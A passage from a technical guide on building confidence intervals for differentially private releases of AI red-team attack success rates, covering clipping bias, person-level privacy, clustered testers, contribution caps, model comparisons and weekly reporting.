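Many publishers would rather not print "−1.3 incidents", so they replace negative counts with zero. This clipping does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it raises some releases and lowers none. The average release is therefore too high. For a true count k with Laplace noise, McGlinchey and Mason give the bias as

e^(−εk)/(2ε).

| True count | Bias at ε = 1 | Bias at ε = 0.5 | Bias at ε = 0.1 |
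|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.8 |
| 40 | none visible | none visible | 0.09 |

Even at ε = 0.1, clipping barely biases the count of 40 successes in the running example. At the same ε, the clipped count for the 2 events in 2,000 conversations averages 6.1, about three times the true count. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) gives another example of clipping having little effect, using the populations of US counties. Some bias is unavoidable in theory, but with moderate noise, none of 1,000 simulated releases gave any county a negative population, so clipping changed nothing.

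A bias of half an event is small compared with the noise in a single release, but it matters when releases are averaged, because averaging reduces only the noise. Suppose a developer publishes a clipped count for each of 52 weeks at ε = 1, and no harmful event occurs all year. The counts add up to about 26. A reader who applies the formula correction to that total gets an interval from 4 to 48, which excludes the true value of zero. Without clipping, the total would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 10.

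McGlinchey and Mason prove that every way of turning a Laplace-noised value into a non-negative one is biased for some true values. When the true count is zero, a released value that is sometimes positive and never negative must have a positive average. They reduce the largest bias by subtracting a constant before clipping. At ε = 1, subtracting 0.35 lowers it from 0.5 events to 0.35, but large counts then average 0.35 too low. Redrawing negative results is worse than clipping them. It also weakens the privacy guarantee, and if the publisher doubles the noise scale to compensate, the released value for a true count of zero averages 2 events.

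Clipping also differs from adjusting noisy counts to add up to a known total. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto, 2020) proves that a least-squares adjustment of this kind adds no bias when the noise is symmetric, because each draw and its mirror image produce opposite errors. Bias appears when the adjusted counts must also be non-negative. Because the total is fixed, whatever clipping adds to the small counts must come out of the large ones. In a table of harms, this would inflate the counts of the rarest harms and reduce those of the most common.

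### Two remedies for a clipped release

The simpler remedy, as for other adjusted counts, is to publish the unclipped value next to the clipped one. Kao and Reiter note that the US Census Bureau released noisy counts without post-processing as part of its 2020 census products. In *Best Linear Unbiased Estimate from Privatized Contingency Tables*, Awan, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use such counts to produce tables that agree with one another. Their method allows negative estimates, so the results stay unbiased and have usable confidence intervals. The adjustments in the bureau's main algorithm reduce the average error but introduce bias and make the remaining uncertainty hard to quantify.

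If only the clipped value is available, the reader can include the clipping in the noise model. For an exact interval, Kao and Reiter clip each simulated release exactly as the publisher did. For a Bayesian interval, the probability of a published zero given a true count x is the probability that noise brought the count to zero or below, which is ½e^(−εx) for Laplace noise.

They conjecture that clipping widens all of these intervals because a clipped value contains less information. For Laplace noise this is only partly right. The exact upper limit rises, since every published zero gives a limit of 3.6 events at ε = 1, including one that was −2 before clipping. The Bayesian interval stays the same, because the probability of a published zero when the true count is x, ½e^(−εx), is proportional to the density of any particular negative release. The unclipped value is still worth publishing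 because readers can then take a plain average without a statistical model.

### Clipping the data

In work on differential privacy, "clipping" often means clamping the individual measurements rather than the release, as in the simulations of Wang and colleagues. This clamping happens before the noise is added, so publishing the unclipped release does not undo the error it causes. Clamping high values biases an average downwards, whereas clipping a release at zero biases it upwards.

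In *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy*, Covington, He and colleagues measured how clipping affects confidence intervals in a simple regression with a true slope of 100 and no privacy noise. When they clipped the top 0.1% of the outcomes, about half of the 95% intervals missed the true slope. When they clipped 1% or 5%, every interval missed it. They call this a "silent failure" because the result looks precise.

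Corrections for clipping bias can fail when too many values are clipped. Covington and colleagues used 50,000 simulated records to test an earlier method that computes estimates on subsets of the data, clips them, and corrects the resulting bias using a private estimate of how many were clipped. Its intervals had 93.2% coverage when the bounds clipped the top 10% of the subset estimates, but 23.7% when they clipped the top 20%. The researchers' own method starts with very wide bounds and narrows them privately, aiming to avoid clipping anything. It had 97.0% coverage in both cases, with standard errors about twice as large.

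Even a count of yes-or-no events needs this kind of clipping if a few people supply most of the events, because the publisher has to cap the number of records per person.

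## When one person contributes many records

In the running example so far, each of the 400 attempts came from a different person. But red teams often consist of a few people who each make many attempts. If 20 people make 20 attempts each, and the noise has to protect each person, the standard error of the rate at ε = 1 rises from 1.5 percentage points to about 6.9. Most of the increase comes from privacy noise, and the rest arises because attempts by the same person resemble each other.

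### What a record-level guarantee leaves exposed

Under a record-level guarantee, changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing all 20 of a tester's records takes 20 such steps, so the factor can reach e^(20ε), which is about 485 million at ε = 1. The tester therefore has a privacy guarantee of only 20ε, rather than ε.

Suppose one person made 20 of the 400 attempts, and a snoop who knows the outcomes of the other 380 wants to know whether hers all failed or all succeeded. The two possible counts differ by 20, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the snoop picks the count closer to the published one, he will be wrong about once in 44,000 releases.

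In its draft guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) gives the example of a customer who bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sold in a month. Noise that protects single purchases hides whether the total was 632 or 633, but it may not hide whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200.

Urania, a system for summarizing chatbot logs, protects only single conversations. Liu and colleagues describe protecting everything one user wrote as an open problem.

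### Noise that covers a whole person

Person-level privacy, also called user-level privacy, treats two logs as neighbours if they differ only in one person's records. If each person can contribute at most m records, the sensitivity of a count is m, so the Laplace scale is m/ε and the noise variance is 2m²/ε². For m = 20 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 successes, in a log that contains 40 successes.

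If the publisher adds this noise to the successes and the failures, it contributes

2m²((1 − r)² + r²)/(ε²N²)

to the variance of the rate r, or 6.4 points of standard error in the example. If the total is public and only the successes get noise, the figure is 7.1 points. As with single records, the two designs make different promises. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) distinguishes a guarantee that also hides how many records a person has from one that treats this number as public. The calculations below put noise on successes and failures unless they state otherwise.

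If each person contributes up to 20 records, ε = 1 per person requires the same noise as ε = 0.05 per record. A publisher can therefore make the same release look 20 times as private by reporting ε per record instead of per person. Cyffers argues that the choice of neighbouring datasets deserves more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

NIST's draft calls person-level privacy the "safest default" and recommends that anyone considering a weaker unit of privacy list the harms it might allow. It also warns about caps on each person's records that reset. A limit of two attempts per day protects what a tester did on one day, but she can still contribute 20 records over ten days. The final version by Near and colleagues keeps the same default, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance.

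### Attempts by one person resemble each other

A skilled tester succeeds more often than a beginner, and most testers reuse their favourite tricks, so outcomes from the same person tend to be alike. The similarity ρ (rho) is the correlation between two such outcomes. It is 0 if knowing who made an attempt doesn't help predict the outcome, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. If the overall success rate is 10% and ρ = 0.1, a tester who succeeds on one attempt has a 19% chance of succeeding on another. Personal success rates then average 10%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points.

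The number of successes among one person's m attempts has a variance made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each variance is p(1 − p), and each covariance is ρp(1 − p). The sum is

mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to the survey statistician Kish. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.1 it is 2.9, so the 400 attempts give as much information as 138 independent ones. The sampling standard error rises from 1.5 points to 2.6. Even if the publisher released the exact rate, the textbook interval of ±2.9 points would contain the underlying rate only about 75% of the time.

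AI evaluations have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations for every pair of outcomes in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.10 times on RACE-H, both reading tests. Miller advises publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a red-team log, that means stating "400 attempts by 20 people". Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation.

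The sampling error of 2.6 points applies if the target is the success rate across the wider population of people who might attack the model. If the target is how often these same 20 testers would succeed on further attempts, the differences between them are fixed, like those between the prompts of a fixed benchmark, and the sampling error is only 1.4 points. The privacy noise is 6.4 points in both cases.

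### Why more prompts hardly help

If n people make m attempts each, N = nm, and the variance of the rate becomes

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/n + 2((1 − p)² + p²)/(ε²n²).

The privacy term no longer contains m, because extra prompts from each person increase, in the same proportion, both the size of the log and the largest change one person can make to the count. In the sampling term, extra prompts shrink only the part with 1 − ρ.

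The table gives standard errors at ε = 1, for a rate of 10% and ρ = 0.1.

| People | Attempts each | Sampling | Privacy noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.6 points | 6.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.2 points | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.1 points | 6.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 1.7 points | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.5 points | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
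| 400 | 20 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

Twenty people are a small sample however many prompts they send. Multiplying their attempts by 50 lowers the standard error by only about 0.1 points. Spreading the original 400 attempts over 100 people cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. Even without privacy noise, 20 people at this ρ could never give more information than 200 independent attempts.

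Recruiting more people is the most effective remedy because privacy noise falls in proportion to 1/n. But it costs money and may change the rate being measured, since the eightieth recruit is probably a less skilled attacker than the first.

### Capping contributions

A publisher can also keep at most k records per person and discard the rest. NIST's draft mentions keeping the first k or a random k. Keeping a random k is safer for an attack success rate, because early attempts may fail more often while a tester is learning.

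Capping does not help with the 20 people who made 20 attempts each. Keeping 5 attempts from each person cuts both the noise on the counts and the number of attempts to a quarter, so the privacy error stays at 6.4 points while the sampling error rises to 3.5 points.

Capping the number of records per person helps when contributions are uneven. Suppose the 400 attempts come from 100 people, of whom 95 made 2 attempts each and 5 made 42 each. Without a cap, there must be enough noise to mask one person's 42 records. The third column below assumes an underlying rate of 10% for everyone on average, with ρ = 0.1. The last column instead assumes that the five heavy users are skilled and account for 35 of the 40 successes.

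| Cap | Attempts kept | Standard error at ε = 1 | Average rate if heavy users are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.3 points | 3.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.6 points | 3.3% |
| 5 | 215 | 3.7 points | 4.3% |
| 10 | 240 | 5.8 points | 5.6% |
| none | 400 | 13.7 points | 10.0% |

A cap of 2 gives the smallest standard error, but with skilled heavy users it lowers the estimated rate from 10% to 3.3%. The corrected interval would be about ±4 points, centred on the wrong rate. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that a strict cap removes what may be the most interesting data. In a red-team log, those data come from the best attackers, so the bias makes the model look safer.

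### Choosing the cap

A publisher who picks the cap by looking at the log leaks information about the heaviest users. To avoid this, the publisher can fix the cap in advance or use part of the privacy budget to choose it. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a study of advertising measurement, uses part of the budget. Each day it counts the records per person and privately selects a quantile of those counts as the cap, using a random selection that favours values close to the target quantile. In the uneven log, aiming for the 90th percentile would usually give a cap near 2, though the randomness could move it. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) studies the same choice for tables of counts.

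Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, derive the cap that minimizes the worst possible error, defined as the largest bias plus the average size of the noise. They assume that the number of records per person is public, and they pull a heavy user's values towards the middle of the range instead of discarding records. Lowering the cap by one record reduces the noise by 1/ε but can add half a record of bias for every person above the cap. The best cap is therefore the kth largest contribution, where k is 2/ε rounded up.

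At ε = 1 this is the second-largest contribution, which is 42 in the uneven log, so the rule imposes no cap. Below ε = 0.4 the cap drops to 2. The rule then replaces each heavy user's failure with 0.48 and each success with 0.52, and a log with a rate of 10% throughout would produce a published rate of about 30%. That can be the best available protection against the worst case, but it is a poor method for a rate known to be low. With fewer than 2/ε people, the published rate is 50% whatever the data. For 20 people, this happens at any ε below 0.1.

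For low rates, a publisher with a public total can do better by capping successes instead of attempts. Suppose the evaluator of the 20-person log decides in advance to count at most 8 successes per person. This reduces the sensitivity from 20 to 8 and the privacy error from 7.1 points to 2.8. If personal success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities that vary between people, the cap lowers the average published rate by only 0.2 points. The total standard error falls from 7.5 points to about 3.8. However, only 8 successes count for a tester who finds a reliable jailbreak and succeeds 20 times.

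### Averaging within each person first

The publisher can also add up each person's success rate and divide by the number of people, n. One person's rate lies between 0 and 1, so the sum has a sensitivity of 1 even if someone made 1,000 attempts. The publisher doesn't need to discard any records. If n is public, the privacy error is √2/(nε), or 1.4 points for the 100 people in the uneven log.

This changes what the publisher estimates. With skilled heavy users, the average over people is 3.3%, while the average over attempts is 10%. The cap of 2 also gave 3.3%, because it weighted everyone equally. The average over people measures how often a typical person gets past the safeguards, and the average over attempts measures the share of incoming attacks that succeed. An accurate interval for one does not answer a question about the other. In the 20-person log the two averages are the same, so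 this method leaves the standard error unchanged.

Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression*, develop the idea for data with repeated measurements of each person. They fit a separate regression to each person's data and average the results. To reduce the noise, their algorithm repeatedly halves the range of allowed values and checks privately whether nearly everyone's estimate still fits inside. In an illustration with 300 people, the range's radius fell from 100 trillion to about 11. Estimates for different people lie closer together when each person supplies more data, so extra records reduce the privacy noise here. The same could happen with success rates, but only until real differences between testers limit how narrow the range can get.

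### Building the interval

For the 20-person log, the standard error of 6.9 points gives an interval of 10% ± 13.5 points, or 0% to 24% after clipping at zero. An interval that ignores both the person-level noise and the clustering is ±2.9 points and contains the underlying rate only about 40% of the time.

The reader needs a value for ρ and cannot get it from the noisy total. The publisher could privately estimate the spread of personal success rates if there were more people, but 20 are too few. The sum of squared deviations of the 20 personal rates from their mean is about 0.25. One person can change this sum by almost 1, so at ε = 1 the noise would be nearly six times as large as the sum.

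The exact value of ρ matters little here. The standard error is 6.6 points at ρ = 0 and 7.5 at ρ = 0.3, so the evaluator can assume a high value and lose little precision. The value matters more as the number of people grows and the privacy noise shrinks. For 400 people with 20 attempts each, an interval that leaves out the clustering is 29% too narrow.

With enough people, a private estimate of the spread works. Sopa and colleagues release such an estimate along with their regression coefficients. They tested the resulting intervals on simulated data with 15 linked observations per person.

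| People | Private interval | Clustered interval, no privacy | Interval ignoring clusters, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89.5% | 94.7% | 52.6% |
| 600 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 52.5% |
| 1,200 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 52.4% |
| 4,800 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 52.0% |

The privacy guarantee in these tests makes two neighbouring datasets at least as hard to tell apart as two bell curves with centres √2 standard deviations apart. The private intervals were 27% wider than the clustered ones for 300 people and 12% wider for 4,800. Ignoring the clusters was a much worse problem than this extra width, and including more people did not fix it.

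Even without privacy noise, clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should wrongly reject a true claim 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. A team of 20 testers is at the upper end of that 11-to-20 range.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian alternative for small evaluations. Each group has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and the number of successes in the group follows from that probability. The reader can use the same model in the parametric bootstrap for a noisy release, but must still choose ρ, then draw a separate success probability for each of the 20 people and apply the publisher's cap to every simulated log.

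### Shared accounts and multiple accounts

A log usually identifies accounts, not people. If a publisher caps and protects each account at ε, the guarantee for a person with five accounts weakens to 5ε. The confidence interval also becomes too narrow. Suppose the 20 testers spread their attempts over five accounts each, so that the log appears to contain 100 people with 4 attempts each. The evaluator calculates a standard error of 2.1 points, but the true one is 2.9, because attempts from different accounts of the same tester still resemble each other. The 95% interval then covers the true rate only about 86% of the time.

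An account shared by several people causes less harm to privacy. Noise that hides the whole account also hides each person who uses it, unless that person appears elsewhere in the log. Sharing reduces accuracy, though, because a cap meant for one person's records discards more of them when it applies to the combined records of several people.

Some records, such as a conversation in a shared workspace, belong to more than one known person. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats each record as a link between all its participants. Its algorithm selects records so that no participant appears in more than b of them, while trying to keep as many records as possible. An evaluator could treat a shared account the same way by listing all its users on every record, but one busy account might then use up each user's limit of b records.

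All of these methods require the log holder to know who made which attempt. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that this conflicts with data minimization, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary, because correct capping needs identifiers that the holder could otherwise delete. The organizer of a red-team exercise can keep a list of participants and match accounts to people before deleting the names. A public chatbot service often cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, so it can guarantee at most per-account protection.

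## Comparing models, categories and weeks from one log

Readers often use safety rates to judge whether a new model resists attacks better than the old one, which type of attack works best, or whether this week was worse than last week. The interval for each of these comparisons has to account for the sampling error and privacy noise of every rate involved. If one person's data affect several of the counts, those counts also have to share the privacy budget.

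### The difference between two models

Suppose an evaluator attacks a new model 400 times and succeeds 24 times, a rate of 6%. The old model, from the running example, had 40 successes in 400 attempts. Both attempt totals are public, and each attempt comes from a different person. Each record belongs to only one model's log, so each success count can be released with the full ε.

The errors in the two rates are independent, so their variances add. The corrected interval for the difference is

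r₁ − r₂ ± 1.96·√(r₁(1 − r₁)/N₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/N₂ + (2/ε²)(1/N₁² + 1/N₂²)).

If the published counts equal the true ones, the improvement at ε = 1 is 4 ± 3.9 percentage points, or 0.1 to 7.9. This interval excludes zero, but the models' separate intervals, 7.0% to 13.0% and 3.6% to 8.4%, overlap, so comparing them by eye would give a different impression.

Lin and colleagues tested an interval of this kind on the 1940 US census, comparing the shares of white and Black men who earned more than the national average. The shares were 49.0% and 29.5%, and the 90% intervals contained the 19.5-point difference about 90% of the time or more.

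Evaluators often run the same prompts on both models. Suppose 20 prompts succeed against both, 20 only against the old model and 4 only against the new one. Only the 24 prompts with different outcomes affect the difference in success rates, so its sampling standard error is 1.2 points, down from 1.9 with separate prompts for each model. The evaluator can release just the two counts that make up the 24. But changing one prompt can lower one count and raise the other, so each count needs noise of scale 2/ε. With privacy noise included, the standard error at ε = 1 is 1.6 points, versus 2.0 with separate prompts. At ε = 0.1 it is 10.1 points, versus 5.4. In this example, using the same prompts helps only if ε is above about 0.6.

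### Ratios and odds ratios

A developer might prefer to say that the new model lets through 40% fewer attacks. This figure comes from the ratio of the two rates, 6%/10% = 0.6, which medical researchers call the relative risk. The odds ratio instead compares the number of successful attacks per failed attack, and here it is (24/376)/(40/360), or 0.57.

Shoham and Ligett derive intervals for both statistics in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*. They apply the delta method to the logarithm of each statistic, which splits the variance into one part from sampling and one from the privacy noise. Let X and Y be the noisy success counts, N and M the public totals, and σ² the variance of the noise on each count, which is 2/ε² for Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.

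| Statistic | Sampling part | Privacy part |
|---|---|---|
| log ratio | 1/X − 1/N + 1/Y − 1/M | σ²(1/X² + 1/Y²) |
| log odds ratio | 1/X + 1/(N − X) + 1/Y + 1/(M − Y) | σ²[(1/X + 1/(N − X))² + (1/Y + 1/(M − Y))²] |

Because the total N is fixed, noise that raises the success count X lowers the failure count N − X by the same amount. Both changes push the odds in the same direction, so for the odds ratio we add 1/X and 1/(N − X) before squaring.

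For the ratio at ε = 1, the sampling part is 1/24 − 1/400 + 1/40 − 1/400 = 0.0617, and the privacy part is 2(1/24² + 1/40²) = 0.0047. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.258. Dividing and multiplying 0.6 by e^(1.96 × 0.258) gives the interval 0.36 to 0.99.

| Comparison | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate minus new rate, in points | 0.3 to 7.7 | 0.1 to 7.9 | −0.2 to 8.2 | −6.5 to 14.5 |
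| Ratio of new rate to old rate | 0.37 to 0.98 | 0.36 to 0.99 | 0.34 to 1.05 | 0.14 to 2.51 |
| Odds ratio | 0.34 to 0.97 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.31 to 1.05 | 0.12 to 2.69 |

Even without privacy noise, the data barely show an improvement. At ε = 0.5, all three intervals include "no change", which is 0 for the difference and 1 for the two ratios. At ε = 0.1, the data are also compatible with the new model being much worse.

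Shoham and Ligett also give an interval for the ratio on the ordinary scale, which at ε = 1 would run from 0.30 to 0.90. The two versions gave similar results in their tests, but those tests used larger counts. With only 24 successes, the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the release.

### Simulations and three medical tables

Shoham and Ligett simulated pairs of groups with 150 records each. The rates were 1/3 and 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2, or 2/3 and 1/3, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2. Coverage stayed close to 95% in every setting for both the ratio and the odds ratio. The noise also biased the estimates slightly upward, but with Laplace noise at ε = 1.25 this bias was negligible compared with the small-sample bias both statistics already have.

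An interval that ignores the noise has slightly lower coverage. The longer 2025 version of the work reports 93.3% coverage for the ratio at ε = 1, with 200 records per group and rates of 50%. That version doubles the noise scale to 2/ε, so the guarantee still holds if a person's record moves from one cell of the table to another. The coverage formula from the third section gives 93.1% for this case.

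The 2026 paper also adds noise to each of three published medical tables 100,000 times and reports the average width of the interval for the ratio.

| Study | Counts in the ratio | No noise | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and heart attacks | 104 and 189 | 0.264 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Smoking and breast cancer | 163 and 150 | 0.362 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.435 |
| Streptomycin for tuberculosis | 51 and 38 | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.668 | 140.9 |

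With counts in the hundreds, the noise barely changes the interval's width at ε = 1. The third table is much smaller. In it, 51 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin survived, as did 38 of the 52 in the control group.

The average width of 140.9 is misleading, because a typical interval at that setting is only about 1.1 wide. The method replaces any noisy count below 1 with 1 to keep the logarithm defined. In about 5 of every 100,000 draws, the noise reduces the count of 38 to this minimum, and the formula then gives an interval nearly 4 million wide. These draws account for almost all of the average. The interval for the odds ratio is more sensitive to noise because it also uses the count of 4. Its average width rises from 14 without noise to 1,101 at ε = 1 and about 62,000 at ε = 0.5.

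The paper gives the noise scale as 1/ε, but its published widths match a recalculation only if the scale is 2/ε. An evaluator who adds noise of scale 1/ε should therefore use the column for 2ε. At ε = 1, for example, the average width for the streptomycin ratio would be 0.52 instead of 0.67.

### Does privacy hurt only weak comparisons?

Shoham and Ligett conclude that privacy has its largest effect "precisely where inference was already difficult". They argue that the sampling part of the variance shrinks like 1/X as the counts grow, while the privacy part shrinks like σ²/X². When successes are rare, the privacy part is therefore larger only if the count is below about σ². At ε = 1 this threshold is 2 successes, which is too few to compare two models even without privacy noise.

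The conclusion depends on σ² being small. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 800 successes, so the noise can make an otherwise clear comparison inconclusive. Suppose the evaluator makes 2,000 attempts on each model, with the same rates of 6% and 10%. Without noise, the ratio's interval is 0.48 to 0.75, which is strong evidence of an improvement. At ε = 0.05, the interval is 0.34 to 1.07, which includes 1.

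Person-level privacy has the same effect at an ordinary ε. Suppose 100 testers attack each model, 20 times each, and no tester attacks both models. At ε = 1 per person, the noise has to mask all 20 of a tester's records, so it is as large as in the previous example. If outcomes from the same tester have a correlation of 0.1, the interval is 0.41 to 0.87 without noise and 0.31 to 1.15 with it. The wider interval includes 1, so it is no longer evidence of an improvement.

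The argument also assumes binomial sampling error. Sampling error is much smaller when the prompts are a fixed list and most outcomes are predictable, so privacy noise can be the main source of uncertainty even in a precise comparison.

The claim holds for single records at ε = 1, though. Readers can check any case by computing the sampling variance and the privacy-noise variance from the published counts, which uses no privacy budget. In the example of 24 and 40 successes at ε = 1, the privacy-noise variance is 8% of the sampling variance.

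### Categories that do not overlap

Suppose the evaluator divides the 400 attempts into five types of attack, with 80 attempts and 8 successes each. Changing the outcome of one attempt affects only one of the five success counts, so the evaluator can release each count at ε = 1, and the five releases together still satisfy ε = 1. Each category's rate has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 without noise.

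This works only if a record cannot change category. If a grader assigns the categories from private text, replacing one record can lower one count and raise another, which doubles the sensitivity. If one person attempted several types of attack, a person-level guarantee has to cover that person's contributions to all of them.

With several 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is higher than 5%. For five independent categories, it is 23%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance that all five intervals contain their true values can use 99% intervals, which raises the half-width from 7.4 points to 9.8.

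### Metrics that overlap

If the evaluator asks ten yes-or-no questions about every attempt, such as whether the model complied, whether it gave working code and whether it added a warning, one record can change all ten counts. Keeping the total at ε = 1 then leaves only ε = 0.1 for each count, which raises the standard deviation of its Laplace noise from 1.4 to 14. For a metric with a rate of 10%, the half-width rises from 3.0 points to 7.5.

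Gaussian noise is the better choice with this many metrics, for the reason given in the first section. The table gives half-widths for a rate of 10% in 400 attempts, with a total ε of 1 and, for Gaussian noise, δ = 0.00001.

| Number of metrics | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 35 points | 13 points |

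The two kinds of noise are about equal at seven metrics.

The evaluator can split the budget unevenly. If the main metric gets ε = 0.55 and each of the other nine gets 0.05, the half-width is 3.2 points for the main metric and 14 points for each of the others. The evaluator has to choose this split without looking at the data.

An evaluator can rewrite some overlapping metrics as separate categories. Suppose they want to count attempts that caused any harm, at least serious harm and extreme harm. Releasing these three counts directly means dividing the budget by three, so each has a noise variance of 18 at ε = 1. They could instead count mild, serious and extreme cases separately and let readers add them up. How much this helps depends on which logs count as neighbours. If the guarantee covers adding or removing a record, each record affects only one of the three counts, so each count has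 a variance of 2 and the total for any harm has a variance of 6. If the guarantee covers replacing a record, as it does for the public total of 400, a record can move from mild to extreme. Each count then needs noise of scale 2 and has a variance of 8. The count of extreme cases is still more accurate than if it were released directly, but the total for any harm is less accurate, with a variance of 24 instead of 18.

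If a publisher releases both a noisy total and noisy category counts, the categories usually won't add up to the total. Awan and colleagues show how to reconcile them with the smallest possible variance. Suppose the noisy total is 44 and five noisy category counts add up to 38, all with the same noise variance. Six noise draws contribute to the gap of 6, so the best correction assigns 1 to each. The reader subtracts 1 from the total and adds 1 to each category, which makes the total and the sum of the categories both 43. This lowers each variance by a sixth and uses no privacy budget. Awan and colleagues' intervals are for the exact counts in the log, so a reader who wants an interval for the underlying rate has to add sampling error.

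However, releasing the total separately makes the category counts noisier, because each success then appears in two counts. At ε = 1, the reconciled total and category counts each have a variance of 6.7. If the publisher released only the categories, each would have a variance of 2, and their sum would have a variance of 10. The separate total is therefore worthwhile only if an accurate total matters much more than accurate categories.

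### Stratified samples

A company with millions of conversations may grade only a sample. To draw a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the conversations into groups called strata, such as topics, and takes a separate random sample from each. The overall rate is the weighted sum of the strata's rates, where a stratum's weight w is its share of all conversations.

Lin and colleagues compare three ways to protect this rate. Let n be the number of records sampled from a stratum and V the noise variance required for a single count.

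- Noise in each stratum, with public sample sizes. Each stratum's rate gets its own noise at the full budget, because a record stays in its stratum. The overall rate then has a noise variance of V times the sum of (w/n)² over all strata.
- Noise on the overall rate, with public sample sizes. One record can change the overall rate by at most the largest w/n, so one draw of noise is enough. Readers cannot calculate the sampling variance from this single number, so the publisher spends half the budget on releasing a noisy version of it. This doubles the noise variance on the rate, to 2V times the largest (w/n)².
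- Noise in each stratum, with private sample sizes. The publisher adds noise to the successes and to the sample size in every stratum.

If 20 strata all have the same w/n, adding noise to each stratum produces ten times as much noise variance as adding it to the overall rate. With a single stratum, it produces half as much.

The simulations used strata of 1,500 to 2,000 people, with roughly 70 to 150 sampled from each. The Gaussian noise on a single count had a standard deviation of about 9, or about ε = 0.56 at δ = 0.00001. The nominal confidence level was 90%, and each setting had 10,000 runs. The table shows coverage and average width in percentage points.

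| Setting | No privacy | Noise in each stratum | Noise on the overall rate | Private sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stratum, rate 50% | 89.3%, 12.7 | 90.1%, 22.8 | 89.4%, 29.5 | 90.1%, 32.7 |
| 20 strata, rate about 50% | 90.2%, 3.5 | 89.5%, 7.3 | 90.2%, 4.3 | 90.2%, 11.1 |
| 20 strata, rate about 10% | 90.2%, 2.1 | 91.9%, 6.7 | 90.4%, 3.3 | 89.9%, 9.6 |

All three methods had about the right coverage, so the choice depends on interval width and on what the publisher wants to release. Adding noise to the overall rate is best for a single headline figure from many strata. A publisher who also wants a rate for every topic needs to add noise in each stratum, which produces the topic rates along with the overall rate. Hiding the sample sizes gave the widest intervals throughout, but releasing successes and failures, as recommended in the section on formulas, would narrow them.

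With a large sample, even a big relative increase in an interval's width can be harmless. Lin and colleagues also estimated the 1940 national unemployment rate, which was 9.3%, from samples in 49 strata. Even when their interval with private sample sizes was eight times as wide as the one without privacy, it was only 1 percentage point wide.

### Weekly releases

Weekly rates resemble separate categories as long as each record belongs to one week. If a company publishes a count for each week at ε = 1, every record still has a guarantee of ε = 1 at the end of the year.

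The guarantee for a person is weaker. Someone who adds just one record every week contributes to all 52 releases, so the weekly privacy losses add up to ε = 52. To keep the annual total at ε = 1, the company could give each week 1/52 of the budget, but the Laplace noise on a weekly count would then have a standard deviation of 74.

Year-to-date rates can waste privacy budget even with record-level protection. If the company recalculates the rate from the raw log every week, records from the first week enter all 52 releases. Keeping the total privacy loss for those records at ε = 1 again requires noise with a standard deviation of 74 in each release. If readers add up the published weekly counts instead, the noise in the annual total has a standard deviation of 10, and the sum uses no additional privacy budget.

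### Why repeated looks break a 95% interval

Publishing every week also causes a statistical problem, even without privacy noise. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, notes that ordinary intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. A monitoring team has no fixed sample size because it checks the results each week and reacts as soon as they seem alarming.

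Suppose the underlying attack success rate is 5% all year, and the team updates a year-to-date 95% confidence interval every week. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing that rate, but the chance that at least one has missed it is about 14% after five weeks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. Correcting the intervals for privacy noise does not change this, because the correction controls the error rate of each interval separately.

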